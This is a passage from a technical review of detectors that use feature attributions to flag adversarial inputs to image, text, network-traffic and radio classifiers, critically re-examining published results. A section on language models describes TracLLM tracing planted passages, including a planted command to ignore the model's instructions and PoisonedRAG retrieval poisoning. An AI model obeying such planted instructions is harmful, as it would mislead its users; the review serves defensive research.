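### Results on known attacks

Yang and colleagues compared multi-layer ML-LOO with three detectors that use a network's internal activations but no attributions:

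- KD+BU combines a kernel density estimate, which measures how typical an image's activations are, with an estimate of the network's uncertainty.
- LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) estimates in how many directions the activations of similar images spread out around the input.
- The Mahalanobis detector measures how far the activations lie from the average for each class, allowing for correlations between neurons.

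They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST. They also attacked a 20-layer ResNet and a 121-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Besides FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, they used three attacks that search for small changes. DeepFool repeatedly approximates the network by a linear model to find the nearest class boundary. The Boundary Attack needs only the predicted labels. JSMA picks a limited number of pixels to change.

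For each network and attack, they made 2,000 adversarial examples from correctly classified test images. They used half of these, with their originals, for training and the other half for testing. The table gives the results for the Carlini-Wagner attack. All columns except the last two show true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Dataset and network | KD+BU | LID | Mahalanobis | ML-LOO | ML-LOO at 5% false positives | ML-LOO AUC |
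|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 23% | 99% | 94% | 98% | 98% | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 1% | 55% | 57% | 86% | 98% | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 6% | 30% | 48% | 33% | 84% | 0.977 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 7% | 0% | 0% | 33% | 70% | 0.967 |

Under the bell-curve assumption, a detector with the last row's AUC of 0.967 would catch about 61% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, but ML-LOO caught 33%. Each test also had only 1,000 normal images, so the 1% threshold depends on about ten of them.

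ML-LOO did much better against FGSM and PGD, catching between 82% and 99% of their examples on these four networks at the same false-positive rate. On the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, however, the Mahalanobis detector caught more Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and Boundary examples than ML-LOO at a 1% false-positive rate. This contradicts Yang and colleagues' conclusion that ML-LOO outperforms the other detectors on every attack that minimises $L_2$ or $L_\infty$ distance.

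The results for the CIFAR-100 DenseNet are unreliable. For all four detectors, the figures for Carlini-Wagner, PGD and FGSM are identical to those for JSMA, DeepFool and the Boundary Attack respectively, almost certainly because of a copying error.

### Mixed confidence levels and unfamiliar attacks

To test high-confidence examples, Yang and colleagues trained the detectors on Carlini-Wagner examples with $\kappa$ drawn at random from the odd numbers between 1 and 29. They did the same for PGD with budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. All tests used the ResNet on CIFAR-10, and the true-positive rates are again measured at a 1% false-positive rate.

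| Test attack | ML-LOO AUC | ML-LOO true-positive rate | Best of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=0$ | 0.711 | 12% | 1% |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed $\kappa$ | 0.840 | 25% | 4% |
| Carlini-Wagner, $\kappa=50$ | 0.988 | 87% | 52% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon=0.005$ | 0.767 | 9% | 1% |
| PGD, mixed $\varepsilon$ | 0.953 | 60% | 20% |
| PGD, $\varepsilon=0.03$ | 0.996 | 89% | 54% |

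Multi-layer ML-LOO detects high-confidence mistakes, and it beat the other detectors in every row. However, training it on mixed confidence levels cut its detection rate for low-confidence mistakes ($\kappa=0$) to 12%, from 86% in the earlier test. Both tests probably used the same images, since KD+BU has identical results in each. An attacker facing the detector trained on the mixture would do best with $\kappa=0$. The operator could run the one-layer test alongside it, but would then get false alarms from both.

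The transfer tests give similar results. Yang and colleagues trained ML-LOO on Carlini-Wagner examples and tested it on the other attacks. They say they did this on all three datasets but report results only for CIFAR-10 with the ResNet. The table compares the true-positive rates, at a 1% false-positive rate, with those of detectors trained on the attack being tested. For PGD, the comparison uses the mixed-budget test because KD+BU's figures match it.

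| Test attack | Trained on this attack | Trained on Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | 92% | 82% |
| DeepFool | 89% | 72% |
| JSMA | 46% | 45% |
| PGD, mixed $\varepsilon$ | 60% | 21% |
| FGSM | 82% | 4% |

Transfer works well to attacks that, like Carlini-Wagner, search for a small change just large enough to cause a misclassification, but badly to FGSM and PGD, which use all of a fixed perturbation budget. Yang and colleagues write that ML-LOO has a significantly higher true-positive rate than the other detectors at low false-positive rates, but at a 5% false-positive rate it caught 14% of the FGSM examples, the fewest of the four detectors.

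Other researchers have had mixed results with ML-LOO. *AdvCheck* (2023) presents a rival detector and reports accuracies for ML-LOO of about 75% to 98% across several datasets and attacks. These figures may be somewhat low, because developers rarely tune a competitor as carefully as their own system. *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (2022) applies ML-LOO to models made of many decision trees, where its performance varied widely. With one common type of ensemble, it was good at finding the adversarial examples closest to the original inputs but worse at finding distant ones. Decision trees have no hidden layers to measure, so this looks like the same weakness seen in the one-layer version.

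### Leave-one-out compared with other attributions

Yang and colleagues state that leave-one-out performed best "among all attribution methods across different data sets". They report results for only one alternative, integrated gradients, which they tested on CIFAR-10 with the ResNet against FGSM, Carlini-Wagner and JSMA. The spread of integrated gradients detected attacks reasonably well, but less well than the spread of leave-one-out scores. Yang and colleagues describe KernelSHAP in their overview of attribution methods but report no test of it or of any other estimate of the ordinary Shapley value.

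Integrated gradients approximate the Aumann-Shapley value, but averaging isn't their only difference from leave-one-out scores. They also use gradients and never remove a single feature from an otherwise complete image. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show whether averaging over subsets helps a detector. The result does fit the finding that attacks mostly change the last component of the Shapley value, which is the leave-one-out score.

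A direct test would compute Shapley estimates and leave-one-out attributions for the same images, with the same replacement values, and compare the ROC curves of their IQRs. On an 8-by-8 grid, leave-one-out takes 65 runs of the network, while a Shapley estimate from 1,000 sampled orders takes 65,000. Sampling fewer orders increases the error in the Shapley estimates, which widens their spread. Suppose the true standard deviations are 0.01 for a normal image and 0.03 for an attacked one. If each estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the measured values are about 0.032 and 0.042, and the ratio between them falls from 3 to about 1.3. This error alone could make Shapley estimates worse than leave-one-out at detecting attacks.

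Until someone runs this test, leave-one-out is the sensible default for measuring spread, because it needs far fewer runs and nobody has shown that the Shapley value does better. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the number of runs is still a problem for large images, and suggest masking only a random sample of pixels. This should work well, because the detector needs only the spread of the scores, not every pixel's score. If the scores follow a bell curve, a sample of 300 pixels gives the IQR to within about 7%.

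The advantage of leave-one-out over integrated gradients has some independent support. *SoK* (2022), a study of explanation methods in computer security, reports that a measure of spread can detect adversarial images if the researcher chooses the measure and threshold separately for each dataset, but that the spread of integrated gradients did not reliably separate normal from adversarial images. One of two security experts interviewed for the study also found little difference between the attribution maps of normal and adversarial images, whereas Yang and colleagues consider the difference visible to the naked eye.

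*PASA* (2024) introduces a detector that adds noise to an input and measures how much the prediction and the attributions change. It compares this detector with a one-layer version of ML-LOO that uses integrated gradients. Beating that version doesn't show that the detector would beat leave-one-out.

### Reconstructing normal attributions

The IQR does not depend on where in the image the large attributions are, so shuffling all the attributions at random leaves it unchanged, even though the resulting map would look nothing like a normal one. A detector can learn what normal maps look like, including the positions of the large attributions, without training on any adversarial examples.

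Ko and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations*, do this with autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then try to restore it. Their attributions are plain input gradients, which are not Shapley values and involve no baseline. For an image that the classifier assigns to class $c$, the map is

$$\phi(x)=\frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x},$$

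where $S_c$ is the classifier's score for that class. Ko and Lim sort the maps of the MNIST training images by predicted class and train one autoencoder $g_c$ for each digit. Each compresses 784 gradients to 64 numbers, so it has to exploit patterns that the normal maps of its class share. Maps without those patterns come out badly.

For a new image, the detector finds the predicted class, computes the map and passes it to the autoencoder for that class. It flags the image if the reconstruction error, for example

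$$\|\phi(x)-g_c(\phi(x))\|_2^2,$$

exceeds that class's threshold. An attacked 3 that the classifier reads as an 8 goes to the autoencoder for 8, which has seen only the maps of images that the classifier called 8 without any attack.

A toy autoencoder with three pixels and one internal number shows the effect. If every normal map for a class is a multiple of $(1,2,0)$, the autoencoder can reconstruct each map exactly from that one number. Its closest reconstruction of the map $(2,0,1)$ is $(0.4,0.8,0)$, so the squared error is $1.6^2+0.8^2+1^2=4.2$.

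Autoencoders can also check the images themselves. *Nowhere to Hide* (2022) describes an autoencoder trained on normal images, which tends to make large reconstruction errors on heavily perturbed inputs. It can also filter small perturbations out of an image, which helps to detect slightly perturbed adversarial examples. Ko and Lim reconstruct attributions instead because attributions can change a lot even when the image hardly does.

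They made adversarial versions of all 70,000 MNIST images and kept those that changed the predicted label. The normal test set was all 10,000 test images, including the few that the classifier gets wrong. The AUCs are averages over the ten digits.

| Attack | $\varepsilon=0.05$ | $\varepsilon=0.1$ | $\varepsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.930 | 0.958 | 0.981 |
| PGD | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.996 |
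| MIM (an iterative attack with momentum) | 0.980 | 0.994 | 0.997 |

In their text, Ko and Lim give the FGSM result at $\varepsilon=0.05$ as above 0.95, which contradicts their detailed figures. More importantly, they used only MNIST and did not test the Carlini-Wagner attack.

Part of the autoencoders' error may also reflect how large the negative gradients are, rather than the shape of the map. The last layer uses a ReLU, which can't output negative numbers, so the autoencoders can't reproduce the many negative gradients unless Ko and Lim rescaled the maps, which they don't mention. A threshold on the overall size of the gradient would be a useful control.

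A detector can check whether the network's decision stays the same when the most important features are masked, instead of learning a typical attribution map. *Attribution-driven Causal Analysis for Detection of Adversarial Examples* (Jha, Jha and colleagues, 2019) ranks pixels by integrated gradients and masks the highest-ranked ones step by step. Normal images mostly kept their labels, while images attacked with DeepFool, FGSM, Carlini-Wagner or PGD did not. The difference was larger for attacks that work on physical objects.

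### Data needs and false alarms

The detectors differ considerably in the data they need:

| Detector | What it computes | Normal training images | Adversarial training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP signatures, MNIST | DeepExplainer estimates for 128 neurons | 27,239 | 26,500 |
| Multi-layer ML-LOO | Spread of leave-one-out scores at many neurons | 1,000 per attack | 1,000 per attack |
| One-layer ML-LOO | Spread of leave-one-out scores at the output | Enough to set a threshold | None |
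| Gradient reconstruction, MNIST | Input gradients | 60,000 | None |

The main advantage of training without adversarial examples is that the detector can't become specialised in the attacks its developers chose. Ko and Lim criticise the SHAP-signature detector for such specialisation, although its overall AUC hardly changed when Fidel and colleagues removed attacks from the training set. ML-LOO's fall from 82% to 4% on FGSM is a better example of the problem.

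Such a detector still needs adversarial examples for testing. An operator can choose a threshold that gives 1% false alarms on normal images, but can't tell from those images how many attacks it will catch. Ko and Lim don't explain how they chose the thresholds behind their accuracy figures. If they picked the ones that best separated normal from adversarial images in the test set, those figures depend on labelled attacks.

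They don't report a true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate either, so their results can't be compared directly with ML-LOO's at a 1% false-positive rate. Their accuracy of 99.0% on PGD with $\varepsilon=0.3$ is possible even with many false alarms, because the test set contained 69,823 adversarial images and only 10,000 normal ones. A detector that flagged every image would be 87% accurate. If the 99.0% covers all these images, the detector made about 790 errors. If all of them were false alarms, the false-positive rate would be 7.9%.

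A detector that learns only from normal inputs is probably more likely to raise false alarms on unusual but harmless images. A supervised detector can learn to ignore grain or blur if its training set includes such images labelled "normal", whereas a reconstruction detector tends to flag whatever its training set lacks. Adding noisy and compressed images to that set should help, but it also trains the autoencoder to reconstruct a wider range of attribution maps, possibly including some adversarial ones. Another option is to check several kinds of attribution at once, as the ensemble ExAD does, but each extra check can add false alarms.

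Using a separate threshold for each class also increases the number of normal images needed for testing. Confirming a false-positive rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 normal images per digit, or 30,000 for all ten, while Ko and Lim's test set had about 1,000 per digit. Collecting these images from the service itself is safe only if attackers have not already added their own inputs to them.

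## Detectors for text, network traffic and other structured data

Text and network traffic give a detector far fewer features than images do; a small CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. *Detecting Word-Level Adversarial Text Attacks via SHapley Additive exPlanations* (Huber, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) adapts Fidel and colleagues' method to text and computes attributions for at most 100 words at a time. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (Sharma, Xue and colleagues, 2025) computes them for 39 statistics of each network flow, a record that summarises a stretch of traffic between devices. Both detectors scored well, but neither was tested against an attacker who knew about it. Many of the attacked traffic records could probably never occur on a real network.

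### Absent words and impossible traffic

Shapley estimates take less computation when there are fewer features. One sampled order of the features takes 101 runs of the classifier for 100 words, 40 for 39 traffic statistics and 3,073 for the image. Exact values are still impractical, because even 39 features have about 550 billion subsets. Each feature is also a word or a named statistic, so an analyst can tell at once that a classifier relied on, say, the time between packets.

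Attackers have less freedom with text and network traffic than with images. They can make a pixel slightly brighter, but in text they have to replace whole words, and the sentence should stay grammatical and keep its meaning. On a network, they can pad packets or send them more slowly, but they can't make the average packet larger than the largest one. The altered traffic also has to carry out the attack, and a flood of requests may no longer overwhelm its target if it is slowed enough to look harmless.

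Shapley values for text require a way to represent an absent word, just as those for images require a way to represent an absent pixel. The defender can delete the word (which moves every later word forward one place), replace it with an "unknown word" marker, or replace it with the word at the same position in a background text. DeepSHAP uses background inputs, so the Shapley values it approximates depend partly on text that nobody would write, made by mixing words from the input and a background text.

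When SHAP mixes features from two network traffic records, the result can be physically impossible. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) lists rules that every real record obeys: durations are never negative, a maximum is at least as large as the mean, and TCP flags are zero in non-TCP traffic. Mixed records can break such rules. Suppose the packets in one flow range from 60 to 400 bytes and those in the background flow range from 500 to 1,000. A record that combines the first flow's maximum with the background flow's minimum describes a flow whose smallest packet is 500 bytes and whose largest is 400.

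This matters because training doesn't determine a classifier's output on impossible records. Let $t=1$ if a flow uses TCP and $s=1$ if it contains the TCP flag that opens a connection, so that $(t,s)=(0,1)$ cannot occur. Suppose two classifiers both output 1 for $(1,1)$ and 0 for $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$, but for the impossible record the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1. With a baseline of $(0,0)$, the Shapley values of $t$ and $s$ for the record $(1,1)$ are 0.5 and 0.5 under the first classifier but 0 and 1 under the second, although the two agree on all possible traffic. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that an attribution method that queries only valid records can't give different attributions for two classifiers that agree on all such records.

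Their protocol-aware version of SHAP uses benign traffic as the background. With KernelSHAP, it also repairs each mixed record before running the classifier on it, while with DeepSHAP it changes only the background. It's not obvious that the protocol-aware version helps a detector. On a neural network, the average correlation between the attributions and the effect of replacing top-ranked features with their means fell from 0.63 to 0.62, and under attack the protocol-aware SHAP values were less stable than the standard ones.

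The same repair shows how much attacks depend on impossible records. With a budget of 0.1, FGSM succeeded against the neural network 63.7% of the time and PGD 74.6%. After repair, the rates fell by about a fifth, to 51.5% and 58.8%. An attacker who searches only among valid records from the start might succeed more often, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work. On the other hand, a record can satisfy all the rules even if nobody could produce packets with those statistics.

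### Word substitutions

Huber and colleagues attack their text classifiers with PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency), which replaces words with synonyms, one at a time, until the predicted label changes. It picks each word based on how much the best synonym changes the classifier's output and how much the output changes when the "unknown word" marker replaces the word. The second measure is a leave-one-out score.

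The resulting texts are fairly realistic. In a human evaluation, PWWS's developers found that they contain correct words, with occasional grammatical errors and shifts of meaning. Huber and colleagues did not run a human evaluation of their own examples.

The classifier is a bidirectional LSTM, a network that processes a text in both directions. DeepSHAP gives each of the 100 word positions one value per class. This makes 400 values for AG_News, a collection of news articles on four topics, and 200 for each of the other three datasets, which contain positive and negative reviews. Huber and colleagues trained three kinds of detector on 80% of the signatures and tested them on the rest. The table shows F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision and true-positive rate. FGWS is a rival detector based on how common the words in a text are.

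| Dataset | Signatures, half of them adversarial | Neural network | Random forest | Support vector machine | FGWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG_News | 100,000 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.90 | – |
| IMDb | 3,580 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| SST-2 | 3,162 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Yelp Polarity | 940 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.89 | – |

FGWS's scores come from its developers' own paper, so the two methods were tested against the same attack and type of classifier but not necessarily on the same texts. The 19-point gap on IMDb is probably too big to come from a difference in texts. Huber and colleagues also claim an 11-point advantage in accuracy on IMDb over the best of several other defences. This comparison is harder to accept because the two accuracies measure different things. Those defences are meant to make the classifier label attacked texts correctly, while the SHAP detector only has to flag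 them.

The scores also allow a rough estimate of the false alarms, which Huber and colleagues don't report. In all twelve results, F1 and accuracy are equal to two decimal places. On a half-adversarial test set with true-positive rate $t$ and false-positive rate $f$,

$$F_1=\frac{2t}{1+t+f},\qquad \text{accuracy}=\frac{1+t-f}{2},$$

and these are equal only if $f=1-t$. If the F1 scores refer to the adversarial class, as they usually do, the best detector wrongly flags about 4% of normal texts on IMDb and about 23% on SST-2.

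Low confidence may explain much of this result, as it may for one-layer ML-LOO, because PWWS stops as soon as the label changes. The values in a signature sum to the output minus the average output, which is about 0.48 in Huber and colleagues' IMDb example. A review confidently classified as negative, with an output of 0.01, has a total of −0.47, and one confidently classified as positive, at 0.99, has a total of 0.51. An attacked review at 0.55 has a total of only 0.07. A detector could therefore flag totals near zero without using how they are divided among the words.

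This explanation fits one of their results on AG_News, where a linear support vector machine scored only 0.67, against 0.90 for the ordinary one. A linear rule can separate one end of a range from the other, but it can't pick out the middle. Individual positions in the signature also mean little, since the seventh word may be "brilliant" in one review and "the" in the next. An overall quantity, such as the total or the spread, is therefore a plausible signal. Huber and colleagues did not include a comparison with a threshold on the classifier's confidence, though it would be easy to run.

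They also examined how much data the detector needs. The random forest's score levelled off at about 3,000 signatures and the neural network's at about 4,000. They name the dataset for this experiment as IMDb in the text but AG_News in the figure. It must be AG_News, because the subsets went up to 10,000 signatures and IMDb had only 3,580. The other three datasets all have fewer than 3,000 training signatures, so their detectors might improve with more data.

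The detectors transferred poorly between datasets. The one trained on Yelp had an F1 score of 0.71 on IMDb and 0.66 on SST-2. Huber and colleagues call this promising because FGWS scored 0.77 and 0.63, but flagging every text gives a score of 0.67 when half the test set is adversarial. The detector trained on IMDb scored 0.56 on SST-2, and the one trained on SST-2 scored 0.42 on IMDb.

Huber and colleagues used only PWWS attacks to train and test the detector, so the results don't show whether it would catch other word-level attacks, let alone whole-sentence paraphrases, which they name as a likely weakness. They also didn't try an adaptive attack. A simple first test would be to let PWWS keep replacing words until the classifier is confident of the wrong label.

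### Fingerprints of network flows

Sharma and colleagues protect an intrusion detection system for the Internet of Things (IoT), which includes networked sensors, cameras and household appliances. Their classifier is a feedforward network that labels traffic flows as benign or malicious. The data come from CIC-IoT2023, which records traffic from 105 real devices and 33 kinds of network attack, such as floods and password guessing. The adversarial attack is a further step, in which someone alters a flow's features to change the classifier's label.

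DeepExplainer computes one value for each of the 39 input features, and these values form the flow's "fingerprint". The detector is an autoencoder like the one Ko and Lim used for MNIST, but with SHAP estimates instead of gradients. Its threshold is a squared reconstruction error of 0.02, the 99th percentile of the errors on unaltered validation flows. The detector was trained without adversarial examples, including any from the three attacks used to test it.

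The test used 10,000 clean flows and 10,000 adversarial ones for each attack. The detector wrongly flagged 45 of the clean flows. The only defence it was compared with, which Sharma and colleagues call the adversarially trained model, wrongly flagged 265.

| Attack | Missed by SHAP detector | Missed by compared defence | AUC, SHAP detector | AUC, compared defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52 | 1,023 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
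| PGD | 0 | 790 | 0.999 | 0.995 |
| DeepFool | 96 | 3,351 | 0.999 | 0.969 |

Sharma and colleagues compared fingerprints with another autoencoder that flags inputs, and no classifier in the experiment learned to label adversarial flows correctly. The result therefore doesn't show that fingerprints beat adversarial training in the usual sense. They also describe the comparison autoencoder's training in two incompatible ways, once as using FGSM examples and once as using only clean data.

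A bigger problem is that it's unclear which flows count as clean. An attacker typically wants the classifier to label a malicious flow benign, so the detector has to tell disguised malicious flows from benign ones. Yet the formula for the training set includes only the fingerprints of malicious flows, and Sharma and colleagues don't state whether the 10,000 clean test flows contain benign traffic. If those flows are all malicious, the 45 false alarms don't show how often the system would flag benign traffic on a working network. In that case the task may even be trivial, because the classifier's label already separates the malicious flows it classifies correctly from those it mislabels as benign. If the test set does contain benign flows, it's surprising that an autoencoder trained on malicious fingerprints reconstructs benign ones so well.

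The altered flows are unlikely to be real traffic. FGSM and PGD adjust each feature separately, and the 39 features include a minimum, an average and a maximum, as well as indicators for protocols such as Telnet. Sharma and colleagues report neither the perturbation budget nor any check that the altered records are possible. Under PGD, the Telnet indicator rose from 37th to 10th in importance, and the time between packets rose from 33rd to 4th. Under FGSM, the time between packets rose to 2nd. A simple check that the average lies between the minimum and the maximum might catch many of these attacks without SHAP, and an autoencoder trained on the raw features might too. The study includes neither as a control.

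Their table of feature importance also has the same values for FGSM and DeepFool for all 39 features, almost certainly because of a copying error. The detection results for the two attacks differ, so the error may be confined to that table.

Even if the false-positive rate stays at 0.45% in use and one flow in 1,000 is adversarial, about four in five alarms would be false. Harmless variation in traffic could raise the false-positive rate. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) describes a control that would help measure this effect. It changes only selected continuous features, within limits taken from validation data. It keeps a changed record only if the label stays the same and the classifier's confidence in an attack moves by no more than 0.05.

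*An interpretable approach for trustworthy intrusion detection systems against evasion samples* (2023) uses similar wording but applies SHAP only to explain its detector's decisions. The detector, a convolutional network, has a reported accuracy of 99.46% in detecting adversarial traffic, but this result is not evidence for attribution signatures.

### A detector that needs the original record

*Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI* (Maseno, Sun and Wang, 2026, *International Journal of Information Security*) studies two sequence classifiers, an LSTM and the simpler GRU. Each input is a window of five consecutive flows from TON_IoT, another IoT traffic dataset, and the classifiers sort these windows into normal traffic and nine kinds of attack. Both were 96% accurate on unaltered data. FGSM with a budget of 0.1 reduced accuracy to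 61% for the LSTM and 51% for the GRU, and the strongest PGD attack reduced it to 33% and 35% respectively.

The 96% is probably too high. Successive windows overlap by four flows, and Maseno and colleagues split the windows at random into training and test sets, so many test windows have a near-copy in the training set.

Their detector has a more basic flaw. It relies mainly on "explanation drift", the average change in the attributions between a clean input $x$ and its adversarial version $x'$:

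$$D(x)=\frac1F\sum_{j=1}^{F}\bigl|\phi_j(x)-\phi_j(x')\bigr|,$$

where $F$ is the number of features. It also measures how many of the most important features the two versions share. An operator who receives an altered flow doesn't have the original, so neither number is available in practice. With the original at hand, comparing the two records directly would reveal the change without any attributions.

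The labels are also a problem because every pair contains an attack. A pair counts as adversarial if the prediction changed and normal otherwise. The AUC therefore measures how well drift separates successful attacks from failed ones, and the false-positive rate on untouched traffic remains unknown.

| Detector and data | LSTM, AUC | GRU, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule, 100 pairs, KernelSHAP | 0.815 | 0.752 |
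| Logistic regression, 100 pairs, KernelSHAP | 0.884 | 0.871 |
| Fixed rule, 2,000 pairs, expected gradients | 0.705 | 0.732 |

The logistic regression, trained on drift and related measures, did best, but Maseno and colleagues report its results only for the 100 pairs and don't describe a separate test set for it. KernelSHAP used 100 masks per explanation, too few for a unique solution if each of the five flows has more than 20 features. The expected-gradients results are estimates of Aumann-Shapley values instead, so the last row differs from the first in method as well as size. The article is also inconsistent about the LSTM's accuracy under FGSM with a budget of 0.03, which is 80% in the text and 74% in the table.

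Maseno and colleagues alter standardised features without checking that the results correspond to possible traffic, and they say they did not test attackers who know about the detector. In their experiments, successful attacks changed attributions somewhat differently from failed ones. A usable detector would have to compare a flow's attributions with something the operator has, such as the typical attributions for the predicted class.

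### Finding injected text in a language model's input

In language models, Shapley values can be assigned to tokens (words or pieces of words) or to longer passages. Some papers use token attributions for purposes other than detection. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) uses them only to illustrate how a detector of harmful prompts judged one role-playing request, and *TokenShapley*, by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, uses them to trace keywords in an answer to their sources.

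The closest experiment to attack detection works with passages. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, look for the texts that caused an answer after the model has given it. One use is to find instructions or false information that an attacker has planted in documents. The value of a set of passages is the probability that the model would produce the same answer from those passages alone:

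$$v(R)=p(O\mid I\oplus R),$$

where $O$ is the answer, $I$ the user's instruction, $R$ the set of passages and $\oplus$ means joining texts together. An absent passage is simply left out. This avoids most of the trouble with absent words, because the remaining passages are still readable.

Planted text is a practical reason to prefer Shapley values to leave-one-out scores. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a user asks when a television season comes out. One passage states the date, and another contains a planted command to ignore the model's instructions and output the same date. The two passages are redundant, like the ears in the cat example, so leave-one-out scores understate the influence of both.

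With 200 passages, each sampled order takes 201 runs of the model. To find the $K$ most important passages, TracLLM divides all the passages into $2K$ groups. In each round, it scores the groups, keeps the best $K$ and splits each of those in half. For $K=5$, this takes at most six rounds with ten groups each, or 66 runs per sampled order. An early round may discard a group that contains an important passage.

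TracLLM's scores are no longer Shapley values, because it averages only the largest marginal contributions, for instance the top 20%. It does this because a passage may matter only when a particular other passage is present. In the cat example, averaging only the top third of the contributions gives each ear 0.6 instead of 0.4, and the total of 1.2 exceeds the network's score of 0.8. The scores therefore no longer divide up the output, though this doesn't matter for ranking passages. TracLLM can also combine several attribution methods by giving each passage its highest score from any of them.

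TracLLM found 89% of the malicious texts planted by PoisonedRAG, an attack that adds false passages for a model to retrieve, on the question-answering dataset NQ. This figure measures how well TracLLM locates planted text when some is present. It has no accompanying false-positive rate, because TracLLM returns $K$ passages for every answer, including answers to harmless questions. To use TracLLM to detect whether an attack has occurred, a developer would need to set a threshold on the scores and test it on ordinary documents, where some passage nearly always has a large and legitimate influence on the answer.

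## Using attributions to repair inputs and models

Detecting that an input is adversarial doesn't reveal its correct label. To recover the label, a defender can change the input, switch off some of the network's units or train the network further on attacked examples. These repairs can work well against the attack they were designed for, but few of the tests include new attacks made against the repaired system.

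### Dropping pixels from attacked images

The simplest repair deletes random pixels, without computing attributions. Ren and colleagues reasoned that this should often undo attacks if they work mainly through high-order interactions, which need most of the image to be present. They attacked ImageNet images that three networks classified correctly, using untargeted PGD under the $L_\infty$ distance and stopping as soon as the label changed. They then deleted a random 10%, 20% or 30% of the pixels and filled each gap with the average of the surrounding pixels. For comparison, they masked a single square covering a quarter of the image, as the training method cutout does. The table shows the share of adversarial examples that regained their correct label.

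| Network | Square mask (25%) | 10% dropped | 20% dropped | 30% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary | 7% | 20% | 36% | 44% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 11% | 29% | 46% | 52% |
| DenseNet-161, ordinary | 11% | 27% | 46% | 56% |
| ResNet-18, adversarially trained | 24% | 22% | 34% | 39% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 24% | 23% | 35% | 42% |
| DenseNet-161, adversarially trained | 36% | 25% | 39% | 46% |

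These examples are easy to correct because the attack stops at the first wrong label, when the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the right one. If the attack continued until the network was confident in the wrong label, the repair would probably correct far fewer of them. The table also has no results for normal images, so it is unknown how much the repair lowers accuracy on them.

It's also unclear whether removing high-order interactions explains the result. On average, dropping a share $\alpha$ of the pixels changes the weight of an order-$m$ interaction in the output from about $1-m/n$ to $1-\alpha-m/n$, or to zero if that is negative. With $\alpha=0.3$, interactions above order $0.7n$ disappear, but those at order $0.5n$ also lose 60% of their weight. Even the lowest orders lose 30%, though Ren and colleagues describe the effect on low orders as slight. Filling the gaps from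 neighbouring pixels also blurs the image and overwrites part of the perturbation. A comparison with ordinary blurring would show how much of the correction comes from blurring alone.

Restoring an attacked image's correct label doesn't necessarily bring the image closer to the original. Ren and colleagues also ran PGD in reverse, pushing attacked images back towards their true class. The average $L_2$ distance from the original image grew from 9.7 to 13.6 for the ordinary ResNet-18, but shrank from 18.7 to 11.5 for the adversarially trained one. A defender can't use this method as a repair, because it requires the true label.

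Adversarial purification means cleaning an input before classifying it. *PurSAMERE* (2026) proposes a deterministic purification method and cites evidence that random methods lose much of their accuracy against strong attacks designed for them. Random pixel dropping may well have the same weakness.

### Cutting harmful points out of radio signals

Attributions can guide the choice of what to remove. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification*, do this for a network that identifies how a transmitter has encoded data in a radio signal. Their simulated dataset covers 11 encoding methods, called modulation types. Each signal has 128 time points, with two numbers per point. The scheme, SHAP-AFT, combines a repair of the input with further training:

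1. A detection network sorts incoming signals into clean and attacked ones. It uses no attributions. Clean signals go to the original classifier.
2. The receiver takes 330 attacked signals whose modulation type it knows, and computes each time point's attribution for the correct class.
3. It adds up each point's attributions over the 330 signals and selects the points with the most negative totals.
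4. It deletes those points from 2,000 attacked training signals and 400 validation signals, and fine-tunes the classifier on the shortened signals.
5. It deletes the same points from every signal flagged in step 1, and the fine-tuned classifier labels what remains.

Dong and colleagues call the attributions Shapley values, but they compute expected gradients, which estimate an average of Aumann-Shapley values. The background set consists of another 330 attacked signals.

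Because the totals cover all 330 signals, the scheme removes the same points from every signal. Suppose two signals with three points each have attributions of (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.3, −0.2). The totals are 0.4, −0.5 and −0.1. If the receiver removes one point, it removes the second from both signals and keeps the third, which harms recognition of only the second signal. Dong and colleagues remove only the most negative points because a point that harms the recognition of one modulation type may help with another. A fixed list of points makes most sense if the attack does its damage at the same positions in every signal, which is doubtful if recordings start at arbitrary moments in a transmission.

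Dong and colleagues support their use of negative attributions by showing that the attribution totals fall, and more of them turn negative, as the PGD budget rises from 0 to 0.025 and 0.1. Much of this follows from how the attributions are calculated, because with a fixed background any attack that lowers the true class's output also lowers the sum of that class's attributions. The trend therefore doesn't show that the attack did its damage at the most negative points.

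### Accuracy of the repaired radio classifier

Against BIM, the version of SHAP-AFT fine-tuned on BIM examples raised accuracy over the undefended classifier at every budget:

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate gain in percentage points | 15 | 38 | 49 | 51 |

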